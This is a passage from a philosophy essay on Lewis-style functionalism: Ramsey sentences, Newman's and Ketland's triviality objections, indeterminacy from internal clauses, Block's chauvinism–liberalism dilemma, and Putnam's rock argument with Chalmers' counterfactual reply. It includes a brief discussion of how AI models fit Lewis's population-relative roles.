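The copied relations hold among the real things exactly where the original relations hold among their partners in the model. The theory is true of the model, so it is also true of the real things under M* and T*. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true, since it requires only that some such relations exist. Any one-to-one pairing ψ will do, so the proof does not depend on what the unobservable things are like.

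Demopoulos and Friedman had asked only that the theory's observable consequences be true, and Ketland (2013) also showed, in *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?*, that this is slightly too weak to guarantee a true Ramsey sentence. He uses a simple kind of case from Johan van Benthem, in which facts about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on stand in for observable facts. The theory adds a property that 0 has, that the next number has whenever a number has it, and that some number lacks. The theory implies nothing false that we can state using only "zero" and "next number". But no property of the numbers meets all three conditions, so the theory's Ramsey sentence is false. A real case of this kind would presumably require infinitely many observable things, so the correction does little to help a functionalist.

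### Pain when "causes" is a variable

To apply the theorem to the mind, let stimuli and behaviour be the observable things, and let mental states be the unobservable ones. Here is a small theory of pain:

- Pinpricks tend to cause pain.
- Pain tends to cause a jerk of the hand.
- Pain tends to cause a cry.
- Pain tends to cause a desire for relief.

Suppose we follow Ketland and replace "tends to cause" with a variable, as well as "pain" and "desire for relief". The Ramsey sentence is then that there are states x and y and a relation R such that R links pinpricks to x, and links x to jerks, to cries and to y. This sentence is true, because we can let x be the growth of Ann's toenails, y the colour of her liver, and R the set of those four pairs.

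Newman's own example of a relation also satisfies the Ramsey sentence. If we call the pain A and its three effects α, β and γ, then "named by letters of different alphabets" links the pain to each effect, as causation does. Unlike causation, this relation holds in both directions, but we can replace it with the one-way relation "the first is named by a Latin letter and the second by a Greek one".

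The theory may also have consequences for behaviour alone, such as that people tend to cry out when pricked. The Ramsey sentence keeps those consequences, but otherwise requires only that Ann have enough inner states. Functionalism would then be no improvement on behaviourism, since it would add only a count of states.

Lewis required that exactly one set of states fit the theory. Raatikainen, in *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, argues that this makes matters worse. If any set of pairs can serve as R, we can exchange the toenails for the liver, or for anything else inside Ann, and adjust R to match. So whenever there are plenty of things to choose from, more than one set of states fits. On Lewis's early view, "pain" would then name nothing. On his later view it would be ambiguous, but he had in mind candidates with much in common, unlike Ann's toenails and her liver.

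Raatikainen also revives Israel Scheffler's objection that a Ramsey sentence can lose a theory's power to support predictions. Suppose that, according to some theory, everyone in pain winces and cries out. Someone who accepts the theory and sees Paul wince has some reason to think that Paul is in pain, and so to expect him to cry out. The theory's Ramsey sentence is that there is some property such that everyone who has it winces and cries out. A property that nobody has meets this condition, so the sentence is logically true and gives no reason to expect Paul to cry out.

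A critic might also try to reach the collapse by induction, without Ketland's definitions. The critic would start with a theory that has one state, one input and one output, such as the theory that pinpricks cause a state that causes people to say "ouch". Many other theories have the same Ramsey sentence, including a neurological theory of reflexes. Adding another input, output or state narrows the range of such theories but never leaves only one. The critic concludes that however long the theory grows, its Ramsey sentence contains no more than the inputs, the outputs and the number of states.

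If a theory of pain and a neurological theory share a Ramsey sentence because both describe a state that pinpricks cause and that makes people say "ouch", the sentence still requires a causal link between the input and the output. It therefore does not follow that the sentence says little beyond inputs and outputs. Lewis wanted this overlap between the two theories because it lets a physiologist discover that a neural state is pain. The induction works only if any relation can replace causation, and in that case Newman's argument had already established the result.

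### Putting causation back

Ketland said he had seen no explicit discussion of how to treat mixed relations and would replace them with variables "pending further clarification". Lewis had in effect settled the matter for psychology decades earlier by treating "causes" as an O-term, part of the old vocabulary. In 1972 he required that vocabulary to be rich enough to describe causal relations among stimuli, responses and "states of unspecified nature". He provided another safeguard in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* by turning all the new words into names, so that his variables stand for things such as states, while linking phrases like "is in the state" remain in the old vocabulary.

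The Ramsey sentence for the theory of pain contains no R. It reads, "There are states x and y such that pinpricks tend to cause x, and x tends to cause jerks, cries and y." The growth of Ann's toenails does not meet this condition, because pinpricks don't make her toenails grow and trimming them would not stop her from crying out.

Newman's relation fails as well. The pain and the jerk have names from different alphabets, but this has nothing to do with why one follows the other. If we renamed the jerk B, the two would no longer stand in Newman's relation, but Ann's hand would still jerk when she was in pain. If we numbed her hand, the jerk would stop, whatever we called it.

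Ketland's proof fails at the step that copies relations from the model onto Ann's states. If M is causation in the model, its copy M* is whatever set of pairs results from matching the model's states arbitrarily with Ann's. Lewis needs the first member of each pair to cause the second, and an arbitrary matching doesn't ensure that. We can repair the proof by treating causation as one of the fixed relations, but then an "empirically correct" model has to match the actual pattern of causes inside Ann as well as outside her. The repaired theorem, which Lewis would have accepted, is that the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if Ann contains states with the causal pattern that the platitudes describe.

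Two dolls show the difference this makes. Both jerk and cry whenever someone pricks them. In the first doll, the pin closes a single switch that moves the arm and plays a recording. In the second, it closes two switches, one for the arm and one for the recording. A behaviourist who looks only at what the dolls would do has to treat them alike, and so does anyone who uses a Ramsey sentence with R as a variable. But the claim that a single state results from the prick and causes both the jerk and the cry is true of the first doll and false of the second, unless having both switches closed counts as one state. Whether it does depends on which groupings of physical states Lewis should allow.

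However, the word "behaviourism" can also cover views that make claims about inner causes. Schlosser's *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* points out that behaviourists could also use Ramsey sentences to escape their circle, if they were willing to quantify over the causal bases of people's dispositions. They would then be making claims about inner causes, so even if functionalism is close to this kind of behaviourism, that would not show that it is only about inputs and outputs.

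Ketland's three kinds of relation also fit psychology badly. On his scheme, a pin's causing a cry, its causing a pain, and the pain's causing a desire involve three different relations, and only the first keeps its meaning in the Ramsey sentence. Yet nobody who says that the pin caused the cry by causing pain means two different things by "cause". Ketland himself remarked that splitting relations such as mass and location this way is strange, but said he adopted the framework because it was the best account he could give of his opponents' view. Cruse (2005), in *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization*, argues more generally that philosophers who rely on Ramsey sentences need not accept the premises that lead to the collapse.

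A function in Lewis's sense is a causal role, like that of the bicycle lock's unlocked state. A table pairing combinations with "open" and "shut" would leave out that state. A critic could reply that a function in mathematics is only a set of pairs, so functionalists who need a relation that is more than a set of pairs have given up their claim to define the mind by its functions. This reply confuses the mathematical sense of "function" with Lewis's.

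### The price of an unanalysed word

Newman foresaw two problems for anyone who took this approach. Once Russell admitted a relation that we know directly, he had to explain how people who have encountered it only among their perceptions could form a concept of it that also covers atoms. He also had to explain why they could not know other qualities of the unperceived world in the same way. Lewis does not face the second problem, because he never held that we know only structure.

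The first question is harder to put aside. Raatikainen asks how O-terms get their meanings. If each is a T-term of some earlier theory, and so on without end, then no word has a fixed meaning and Newman's original argument applies to the whole of language. In a 1984 passage that Raatikainen quotes, Lewis warned that on such a view "any world (almost), whatever it is like, can satisfy any theory (almost)". So "causes" cannot get its meaning entirely from its role in a theory whose other words are equally unexplained.

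Adding a clause to common-sense psychology that R must be causation would not help if "causation" were then replaced with a variable like everything else. Raatikainen makes this complaint about Lewis's later proposal that only natural properties can occupy roles, because he thinks "natural" is itself a theoretical word that would have to be replaced too. Lewis can reply that people understand "causes" before they have any theory of mental states. A child who knows that the ball broke the window already has a causal notion, and the platitudes about pain apply that notion to something inside a person. This claim about how people learn a word seems right, but Ramsey's method does not explain it.

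According to Raatikainen, David Chalmers thinks that Newman's problem goes away once some words keep their meanings, and Raatikainen replies that Chalmers has underestimated it. Each is partly right. Ketland's theorem shows that keeping the meanings of observational words alone is not enough. But if causal words keep their meanings too, the main step of Raatikainen's argument against unique realisation fails, because we can then exchange inner states only in ways that preserve what causes what.

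### Doing without the formula

Anyone who still distrusts the Ramsey sentence could look for another formal method, do without one, or give up functionalism. Many of Lewis's followers in effect do without one. The generalised version of his method is known as the Canberra Plan. Raatikainen distinguishes a formal version of the plan, which depends on Ramsey sentences, from an informal one. In the informal version, a philosopher collects the platitudes about pain, works out what pain is supposed to do, and leaves scientists to find what does it. This version doesn't replace any words with variables, so Newman's objection doesn't apply to it.

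Raatikainen thinks the informal version has its own gap. Scientists are supposed to discover which physical state occupies the role, but the platitudes describe the role in everyday words that physicists don't use. He imagines John, who wants to please his boss and so speaks up for the boss's proposal at a board meeting. John may see that the boss is present by looking across the table or at a screen, and he can express agreement in countless ways. No description in the language of physics covers just these cases.

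The example also raises a difficulty about causation. If John had not wanted to please his boss, he would not have agreed. Suppose his desire consists in a neural state P₁, but without P₁ he would have had the same desire through a different state, P₂. Then he would have agreed even without P₁. Raatikainen favours the view that a cause must make a difference to its effect. On that view, the desire caused John to agree and P₁ did not, so P₁ does not occupy the role of the desire.

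Lewis can answer the first part of this objection, because his platitudes were always about things like elephants and umbrellas, and he allowed different neural states to occupy a role in different species, or even in different people. The case of P₁ and P₂ is harder for him because both are possible states of one man. It threatens his claim that the desire is a neural state, but not his definition of the desire by its role, since Raatikainen agrees that the desire caused John to speak up. The case also shows that, because Lewis answers Newman by appealing to the ordinary meaning of "causes", which states occupy a role will depend on what that meaning turns out to be.

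### What is still a variable

Even with causation fixed, the names of the mental states are still variables. This is mostly harmless for pain. A state that pinpricks cause, and that in turn causes jerks, cries and a desire for relief, is plausibly pain. If two states inside Ann had exactly the same causes and effects, the theory would not determine which was which, but this is unlikely for pain because common sense links it to injury and behaviour in so many ways. States with fewer such links are easier to exchange, and the number of possible exchanges depends on how the theory's clauses are distributed among the states.

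"Believes" is also a T-term, so the Ramsey sentence replaces it with a variable for some relation between people and propositions. Because the meaning of "causes" is fixed, we can't substitute Ann's toenails for the inner state that makes her pick up her umbrella. But that fixed meaning doesn't by itself settle which proposition the state relates her to. We could pair the state with the proposition that the day will stay dry without changing any causal connection among her states, her surroundings and her movements.

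Some of the platitudes exclude this pairing. One is that dark clouds tend to cause a belief that it will rain, where "dark clouds" and "it will rain" are old words that keep their meanings. This platitude excludes the pairing because it mentions both a stimulus and a proposition, but many beliefs, such as the belief that Mozart was a Freemason, have no platitude of this kind. Newman's objection therefore does not show that Ann's inner states could be anything, but a version of it still applies to the relation between those states and what they are about.

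## What follows when internal clauses dominate

When most of a theory's clauses link mental states only to one another, the theory may fail to identify the states it names. Unlike Newman's objection, this problem arises even if "causes" keeps its ordinary meaning. If two parts of the causal pattern that the clauses describe are alike, the states in one can swap places with those in the other, and the theory fits as well as before. A few links to stimuli or behaviour prevent this if they attach in the right places. An irregular pattern may not need any such links to tell the states apart, but internal clauses alone never settle what the states are about.

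### The core of the mind

Godfrey-Smith, in *Materialism, Then and Now*, explains why beliefs and desires depend so heavily on internal clauses by discussing David Armstrong's 1968 causal theory of the mind. Armstrong took a mental state to be primarily a state apt to bring about a certain sort of behaviour. This works fairly well for perceptions and intentions, which are close to sensory input or behaviour. Beliefs and most desires are further from both, in what Godfrey-Smith calls the core, and have no usual effect on behaviour of their own. For example, someone who believes that Baltimore is in Maryland may give the wrong answer on a quiz show, even with a million dollars at stake, because she suspects a trick or thinks the money would corrupt her.

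A belief without an output clause of its own can still affect behaviour through other states. In a 1926 paper, Frank Ramsey proposed that people choose the action with the highest expected utility. If so, Godfrey-Smith points out, small differences in behaviour, such as whether someone would walk 100 or 120 yards out of her way to ask for directions, are evidence of small differences in belief and desire.

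### Six states and eight assignments

Ann is standing at a machine with two buttons. The left button gives coffee and the right one gives soup. A theory of Ann names six distinct states:

- x₁ is her belief that coffee is ready, x₂ is her desire for coffee, and x₅ is her decision to press the left button.
- x₃ is her belief that soup is ready, x₄ is her desire for soup, and x₆ is her decision to press the right button.

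The theory has only two clauses: x₁ and x₂ jointly cause x₅, and x₃ and x₄ jointly cause x₆. Suppose a scientist looks inside Ann and finds six states, a to f. States a and b jointly cause e, states c and d jointly cause f, and there are no other causal links among the six. Of the 720 ways to match the six names with the six states, eight fit the theory.

| | x₁ (belief: coffee) | x₂ (desire: coffee) | x₃ (belief: soup) | x₄ (desire: soup) | x₅ (decision: left) | x₆ (decision: right) | Excluded by |
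|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | a | b | c | d | e | f | nothing |
| **2** | b | a | c | d | e | f | light clause |
| **3** | a | b | d | c | e | f | sound clause |
| **4** | b | a | d | c | e | f | light clause |
| **5** | c | d | a | b | f | e | press clause |
| **6** | d | c | a | b | f | e | press clause |
| **7** | c | d | b | a | f | e | press clause |
| **8** | d | c | b | a | f | e | press clause |

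We can exchange a with b, c with d, or the whole group a, b, e with the group c, d, f. Each exchange preserves the pattern of causes, and since we can make or skip each of the three, there are eight possible reshufflings. Mathematicians call a reshuffling that preserves a structure's relations an automorphism. Since the theory describes the whole pattern among Ann's six states, it fits them in exactly as many ways as the pattern has automorphisms, including the one that leaves every state in place.

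In the first row, a and c are Ann's beliefs, but in six of the other seven rows at least one of them is a desire. The two internal clauses therefore don't even settle whether a state is a belief or a desire, because the "jointly cause" relation still holds when the two are swapped.

Adding links to the outside reduces the number of possible assignments. If x₅ causes Ann to press the left button, and only e does this, four assignments remain. Suppose also that a light comes on above the left button when coffee is ready, and that this light causes x₁. If the light causes a and none of the other three states that could be x₁, two assignments remain. Finally, suppose a buzzer sounds when soup is ready and causes x₃. If the buzzer causes c but not d, only the first row remains.

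If the light clause had come first, it would have excluded six assignments at once, because anyone who identifies x₁ can also identify its partner x₂ and the decision they cause. The sound clause would then have excluded one more, leaving none for the press clause to exclude. Two well-placed clauses therefore identify all six states, whereas three clauses, one for the light and one for each button, leave two assignments because none of them distinguishes c from d.

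If a theory describes ten separate groups of states, all with the same internal pattern, the groups can change places in 10! (3,628,800) ways. If each group also contains a belief and a desire that can change places, as Ann's do, the total is about 3.7 billion. Linking one group to its own stimulus leaves 9! ways of arranging the other groups, and linking five groups, each to its own stimulus, leaves 120.

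### Patterns that do not repeat

An extra internal clause can also identify the states. Suppose we add the clause that wanting soup tends to make Ann want coffee as well, so x₄ tends to cause x₂. Suppose also that d tends to cause b inside Ann. The first row is the only one in which x₄ is d and x₂ is b. The theory now identifies all six states, although none of its clauses mentions a stimulus or a movement.

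Ann is not a special case. In mathematics, a graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. In 1963 Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that almost all finite graphs have no automorphism except the one that leaves every dot in place. As the number of dots increases, the proportion of graphs with any other automorphism approaches zero. So internal clauses need not leave many assignments open, and a large, irregular web of causes will probably have only one.

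Common-sense psychology is not a random web, however, because many of its clauses are general rules that apply to every proposition alike, such as the one about inferring q from p and "if p then q". Each of these rules repeats one pattern many times, and repeated patterns make exchanges possible. Any irregularity has to come from platitudes about particular subjects, such as the one linking pain with a desire to be out of pain.

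Identifying a state also does not settle its content. The words "coffee" and "soup" occur only in the names of Ann's states, so they disappear when variables replace the names. Suppose Ben is standing at a jukebox, believes that it has some jazz and some blues, and wants to hear both. If wanting blues tends to make him want jazz too, the theory of him has the same Ramsey sentence as the theory of Ann. State d is the only state of Ann's that fits the fourth place in the pattern, but that place belongs to a desire for soup in the theory of Ann and to a desire for blues in the theory of Ben.

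Treating belief as a relation to propositions, as Lewis did, rules out only some exchanges of content. Any exchange must then preserve the logical relations among the propositions, so "soup is ready" cannot be swapped with "soup is ready and coffee is ready", because the second entails the first and the first does not entail the second. But "soup is ready" and "coffee is ready" are logically alike, and the general rules about inference would hold just as well if they were swapped.

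### What Lewis concluded when several assignments fit

In 1972, Lewis considered what to say if the detective's story were true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and also of Green, White and Scarlet. He was most inclined to say that the story was false and that "X", "Y" and "Z" named nobody, because nobody is *the* occupant of a role that two people occupy. He applied the same rule to overlapping triples, such as Plum, Peacock and Mustard alongside Green, Peacock and Scarlet, even though Peacock is Y in both.

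*How to Define Theoretical Terms* gives the reasoning behind this. Any choice between two realisations would be arbitrary, and people who accept a true theory seem to understand its terms without making an arbitrary choice. Lewis thought it reasonable to hope that a good theory in fact has only one realisation, so he treated a theory with several as a failure. He did not claim that a good theory could not possibly have several, and he conceded that if theories could never avoid having several, we could not reasonably dismiss them for it.

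The 1972 rule gives a harsh result for Ann. Suppose her theory has the press clause and the light clause but no sound clause, so the first and third rows both fit. These rows differ only on c and d, and both count a as the belief that coffee is ready. But because two complete assignments fit, all six names fail to refer, so Ann has no belief about coffee either.

By 1994 Lewis, following Hartry Field, held that a name with several candidates is ambiguous instead of empty, which limits the damage to the names affected. The name for Ann's belief about coffee refers to a, and the only open question is which of c and d is her belief about soup. Even if all eight assignments fit, some facts about her are settled, because in every row e and f are decisions, and a and b are a belief and a desire that go together.

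A theory in which most clauses are internal is likely to leave some states unidentified. That would weaken Lewis's argument that mental states are neural states, which needs a premise such as "the belief that soup is ready is *the* occupant of such-and-such a role". If two states occupy the role, scientists can at best discover that the belief is one or the other.

### Few clauses and few channels

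A theory may have few external clauses for either of two reasons, which are easy to confuse. People may know no platitude that links a certain belief to the outside world, or the system may have few channels, meaning routes by which it and the world affect each other. People who believe that Mozart was a Freemason have plenty of channels, including eyes, ears and hands, but common sense has no clause linking those channels to that particular belief.

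Conversely, a single channel can support many clauses if it carries different signals. Suppose we replace Ann's light and buzzer with a wire that clicks once when coffee is ready and twice when soup is ready. Together, the clauses "one click causes x₁" and "two clicks cause x₃" exclude exactly the same assignments as the clauses about the light and the buzzer did. So a system that handles only text, as some language models do, need not have indeterminate states just because it has one kind of input and one kind of output.

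Unfamiliar input and output channels cause a different difficulty, because the platitudes mention familiar ones. The clause about an elephant in front of open eyes doesn't apply to a creature that has no eyes. Applying the theory to such a creature requires restating the theory's inputs and outputs in more general terms, and it is hard to say how general they should be.

### Block's dilemma

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block (1978) doubted that any description of inputs and outputs would be both specific enough and general enough. He argued that functionalism "tacks down" mental states only at the periphery, so a wrong description of inputs or outputs would undermine the whole definition. He called a theory chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them, and liberal if it attributes minds to things that don't.

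Describing inputs and outputs as nerve impulses is chauvinist, since it excludes any machine without nerves. Describing outputs as movements of arms and legs excludes snakes and imaginary creatures that communicate and handle things by emitting magnetic fields. Joining separate descriptions for every species with "or" would not explain what those creatures have in common, and it would leave out any species that might have existed but never did.

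The most general functional description only numbers the inputs and outputs. Block imagined a wealthy sheik who takes control of Bolivia's economy and makes its states cause one another in the same pattern as his own mental states. The sheik may choose any economic quantities, even the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block was certain that the Bolivian economy could not have mental states, however much anyone tampered with it.

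Numbering the inputs and outputs would not increase the number of assignments that fit Ann. Even with variables in place of "light", "sound" and "left press", the pattern identifies all six of her states, because only one produces an output and only two respond to an input. But the theory would also fit any economy with six states in the same pattern. A theory can therefore determine which state fills each role in everything it fits and still fit far too many things.

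Block had a further argument against physical descriptions. He imagined a man with burns so severe that his best way of communicating is by Morse code in the electrical activity of his brain. An exciting thought produces a dot, and a dull thought produces a dash. Functionalists had argued that no physical description fits the inner states of all creatures with minds, because different creatures can have such different insides. If that is right, no physical description fits all their outputs either, since this man's outputs are changes in his brain. Describing the outputs by what he means to say would use the mental words that the theory is supposed to define. Block thought this left functionalists with the burden of producing a description that works, though he did not think it refuted functionalism.

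Lewis compared three ways of describing a footballer's kick. The conditional one, which specifies where a ball would have gone if there had been one, comes closest to what Block asked for. It is far more specific than "output 1" and, unlike a measurement of a human knee, could also be true of a space alien in free fall, if the alien had some sort of foot. We could extend it to the burned man by saying that his brain activity changed in such a way that a suitable printer, if connected to it, would have printed the word "help". The problem is the word "suitable", because a sufficiently contrived printer would print "help" in response to any change in anything.

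In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar uses a similar point against Armstrong. Surgeons detach the brain of a sane man, Joe, and reconnect it to his body differently, so that he behaves as if he were insane. Joe's brain is in the same condition as before, so he has presumably not gone mad. Yet his brain had the power to produce this behaviour all along, given the right connections. So the effects a brain could have under some arrangement or other do not determine what its owner believes. The obvious remedy, which Lewis relied on, is to consider only the connections that are normal for that kind of creature.

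### The paralytic and the madman

A total paralytic satisfies no output clauses, because none of his states makes him move. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis discussed a madman whose pain has neither the usual causes nor the usual effects, and a Martian whose pain has both but whose insides are nothing like ours. He wanted to allow that both are in pain. According to Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, Lewis held that someone is in pain if he is in the state that occupies the role of pain in the appropriate population. Four considerations help to decide which population that is:

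- whether it is our own, since "pain" is our word
- whether the individual belongs to it
- whether he is a normal member of it
- whether it is a natural kind, such as a species

All the considerations favor Martians as the population for the Martian, except that they are not us. All but one favor humans as the population for the madman, the exception being that he is not a normal human. The considerations can conflict, because the madman is a normal member of the population of people who are mad in the same way, and Lewis has to say that being human counts for more.

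In 1983 Lewis extended this to belief and desire, using a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, as a model. In these calculators, a hardware state S is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. Suppose one calculator has a manufacturing defect, so S does not play its normal role in it. Anyone who studied that calculator in isolation would have no reason to interpret S that way. But it is still a 58C, and when it is in state S it has that number in register 17. Similarly, Karl may count as believing he is a fool because he is in the state that normally plays the role of that belief in human beings, even if the state does not play that role in him.

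An individual's kind can supply external links that the individual lacks. Suppose Ann loses all contact with the light, the buzzer and the buttons. Considered alone, her states then fit eight assignments. But if, in human beings, the light normally causes state a, the sound normally causes state c, and state e normally leads to a press of the left button, the first row is correct for Ann too.

Lewis presented this as a compromise between the intuition that a mental state can sometimes fail to play its usual role and the intuition that what Karl believes should not depend on anyone else. On Lewis's view, Karl's states are entirely inside him, but what makes them beliefs and desires depends in part on others of his kind. This dependence is limited because most members of a kind cannot be exceptions.

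Schwitzgebel finds it bizarre that whether someone is in pain should depend on how a state functions in other people. Suppose a madman is in the state that plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in him and a few others. Lewis's account implies that he is in pain. If he kills everyone in whom that state plays its usual role, he becomes a normal member of the remaining human population, and his pain turns into hunger. An anonymous reader replied that the appropriate population can be extinct, just as a prototype car built without seat belts is still an unusual example of its model even if the maker goes bankrupt before building another. Schwitzgebel answered that pain would then depend on distant history that has left no trace in the sufferer.

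Lewis could also reply that killing people does not remove every normal case from the comparison, because his kinds include some of the ways their members might have been as well as the way they are. This blocks the murderer's plan only if his victims survive in the relevant possibilities, and Lewis gave no rule for choosing those possibilities.

Pelczar raises two other cases. In one, a freak accident of atoms produces a paralysed human being who belongs to no population but his own. Lewis's account seems to imply that he has no beliefs. In the other, a state that plays the role of belief in half the population plays the role of desire in the other half, as though the first row of Ann's table were true of half of humanity and the fourth row of the rest. Pelczar concludes that nobody in this population would have beliefs on Lewis's account, though he notes that Lewis would say there was no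 determinate fact about whether they did. Lewis could count the accidental man as human because he resembles us, as with Swampman. A genetic difference separates the two halves of the divided population, so Lewis could treat each half as a separate kind.

### What kind an AI model belongs to

Lewis interpreted the states of a defective 58C calculator by their role in other 58Cs. He could do the same for an AI if a faulty computer scrambled one copy's output, because companies run many copies of the same trained network, and these are more alike than calculators from the same factory. But if something went wrong in training, every copy has the same peculiarity, so no copy can serve as the normal case.

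A larger kind might include every model with the same design and similar training. But Lewis's method assigns contents to physical states, so it needs states that recur across members of the kind. Networks that begin training from different random numbers may do the same job with different internal states, and then the typical role of a state across the kind is undefined. Lewis considered this possibility for people, writing in a footnote that if human brains differed enough, the relevant kind might contain only Karl and some of the ways Karl might have been. He would accept a kind with one member if the facts required it, but not as a matter of principle. If a model is the only one of its kind, considering what is typical adds little beyond considering what the model would do with other inputs.

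Further training can make it unclear whether two versions of a model belong to the same kind. Suppose engineers take a model that answers questions about explosives and train it to refuse. A state that used to lead to an answer now leads to a refusal. If both versions belong to one kind, the newer one may be like a paralyzed person, who has the usual state without its usual effect. If they belong to different kinds, the state may have a different content in each. Lewis accepted that attitudes can be indeterminate where a creature's kind is unclear, and this may happen more often with AI models than with people.

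Pelczar avoids the question by considering only how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, wherever the brain is and whatever other brains are like. On his view, a robot whose brain was a future version of GPT, and matched yours in this respect, would have your beliefs. He admits that he has no obvious way to explain why a given disposition is a belief, whereas Lewis can point to its role. Pelczar also gives up the internal clauses. He accepts that Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up every response in a vast collection of spreadsheets, has a mind if its responses match a person's. On Lewis's theory, Blockhead would also need one state that is its belief and another that is its desire, which together cause its decision.

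### Beliefs about one's own mind

Some internal clauses concern people's awareness of their own mental states, such as the clause that people in pain tend to believe that they are in pain. Lewis wanted such clauses. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he counts causing the judgement that one is in pain as part of pain's role. In 1972 he had considered a strict requirement that nobody believes she is in pain without being in pain. Nobody could then falsely believe she was in pain, but only because a person who had the state that normally fills the role of that belief, without the state that normally fills the role of pain, would not count as having any mental states at all. He neither accepted nor rejected the requirement.

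Bealer, in *The Self-Consciousness Argument*, contends that such clauses defeat Lewis's method. His example is the principle that someone who is thinking something, and is introspecting, will think that she is thinking something. The word "think" has two jobs here. It relates the person to what she thinks, and it also helps to describe what she thinks. If R replaces "think" and S replaces "introspect", the clause becomes:

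If someone Rs something and Ss, she will R that she Rs something.

In Ann, the relation that fits R is a physical one that depends on her neurons. So when Ann introspects, the clause implies that she thinks she stands in that physical relation to something. But Ann may never have heard of neurons, and she thinks simply that she is thinking. Bealer adds that Ann and a Martian could each notice that they were thinking, and could agree that someone thinks something. They could not share these thoughts if Ann's were about her physical relation and the Martian's were about his. A functionalist can avoid these problems by leaving the second "think" in place, but then the definition of "think" contains the word "think".

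One possible escape is to deny that a variable may replace a word inside a "that" clause. For example, if Ann thinks that the smartest spy is a spy, it doesn't follow that she takes anyone in particular to be a spy. Bealer answers that this is a fact about descriptions such as "the smartest spy" and does not carry over to verbs such as "thinks". He adds that Lewis would agree that such replacement is allowed, since Lewis assumed in 1972 that variables could replace his T-terms wherever they occurred.

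A better reply distinguishes the physical relation that plays the role of thinking in Ann from the more general relation of having something or other that plays it, which she shares with the Martian. What she notices is that she stands in the general relation. Using T for that relation, the clause becomes:

If someone Rs something and Ss, she will R that she Ts something.

The definition then adds that T is the one relation that holds between a person and a proposition whenever the person has some R that fits the theory and stands in R to that proposition. The definition now contains no mental words. Bealer grants that a definition of this form escapes his dilemma, but he objects that the variable T stands for thinking itself, so the definition no longer explains thinking entirely by the physical relations that realise it. This objection is strong against functionalists who promised such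 an explanation, but weaker against Lewis, who promised only to define mental words in old vocabulary and whose variables had always stood for mental states. Lewis would still have to show that exactly one relation meets the condition, which is harder than usual because the theory that R has to fit now mentions T.

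## Which physical states may count as occupying a role

Whether a single state makes the second doll both jerk and cry depends on whether having both switches closed counts as a state. The same question about what counts as a state arises for people. Ann has expected rain on hundreds of occasions, and her brain was probably never in exactly the same physical condition twice. To say she was in the same state each time is to group many physical conditions together. If every grouping counts as a state, almost anything can occupy a role, even if "causes" keeps its ordinary meaning.

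### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument of this kind in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a list of states and rules for moving between them. In the simplest ones, which have no inputs or outputs, each state always leads to the same next state.

Take an automaton with two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other. Over three steps it goes A, B, A. Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:03. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in the same complete physical condition twice. Let s₁ be the group of conditions it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the group for the second minute, and s₃ the group for the third. Then define two states of the rock:

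- a = s₁ or s₃
- b = s₂

The rock passes through states a, b, a, just as the automaton passes through A, B, A. The method works for any automaton without inputs. If seeing clouds leads to expecting rain, and expecting rain leads to deciding to stay in, then s₁, s₂ and s₃ can occupy those three roles, and the rock counts as having decided to stay in by 12:03.

Ketland's theorem depended on letting any set of pairs count as causation. Putnam tried to keep causation and was permissive only about what counts as a state. He argued that being in state a causes the rock to enter state b, because someone who knew the laws of nature, the rock's condition in the first minute and everything that acted on it afterwards could deduce its condition in the second minute.

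### Transitions that never happen

Chalmers (1996) argues in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that the rock doesn't implement the automaton just because it went from a to b once, in the actual circumstances. If the automaton goes from A to B, the system would have to move to a state matching B whenever it was in a state matching A, however it had got there. Putnam's deduction doesn't establish this, because it uses facts about what acted on the rock during the second minute. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock might have been in a condition outside s₂. The automaton may also have states that a particular run never reaches. If C leads to D, the system must contain something that would move from a C-state to a D-state, and Putnam's construction doesn't provide this.

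Putnam distrusted claims about what would have happened because, on Lewis's theory of such claims, they depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible situations. Chalmers answered that his requirement covers all or nearly all situations in which the system is in the state, much as the law of gravity covers any two masses, so it does not involve similarity. Lewis's theory of mind needs requirements of this sort anyway, because its platitudes describe what states tend to cause and the contents it assigns have to fit any evidence that might arrive.

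Some critics doubt that what a system would have done in other circumstances can matter. Tim Maudlin asked how blocking an idle connection in someone's brain could change that person's experience, and Bishop also opposed Chalmers on this point in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. The worry is more serious for experience than for attitudes such as a fear of clowns, which someone can have without ever meeting a clown.

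Chalmers went on to show how easily a system can meet his requirement. Suppose it contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting it is given. Write [2, 1] for the condition in which the clock is at its second state and the dial is at 1. Now take an automaton that goes from A to B, from B to A and from C to D. If the dial is actually at 1, we can match [1, 1] with A, [2, 1] with B and [3, 1] with A. We can then match [1, 2] with C and [2, 2] with D, so that the system would have gone from C to D if the dial had been at 2. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, so anything with a clock and a dial implements all of them. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial, and radioactive decay might serve as a clock.

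Chalmers accepted this result and concluded that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing minds. Their states can only follow one another in a fixed order, whereas what a person does next depends on what happens to her.

Adding inputs rules out the clock and dial, because the clock would run the same way whatever the input was. But it does not rule out a system that keeps a complete record of its inputs. Such a system is in a different condition after every possible sequence of inputs, so we can match each condition with the state the automaton would have reached after that sequence. Chalmers showed that any system with such a record and a dial implements every automaton that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. For example, suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way.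 With a record and a dial attached, the first machine implements the second. Chalmers called this result counterintuitive. If minds depended only on automata of this kind, two people who behaved alike would have the same mental life as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

### States with independent parts

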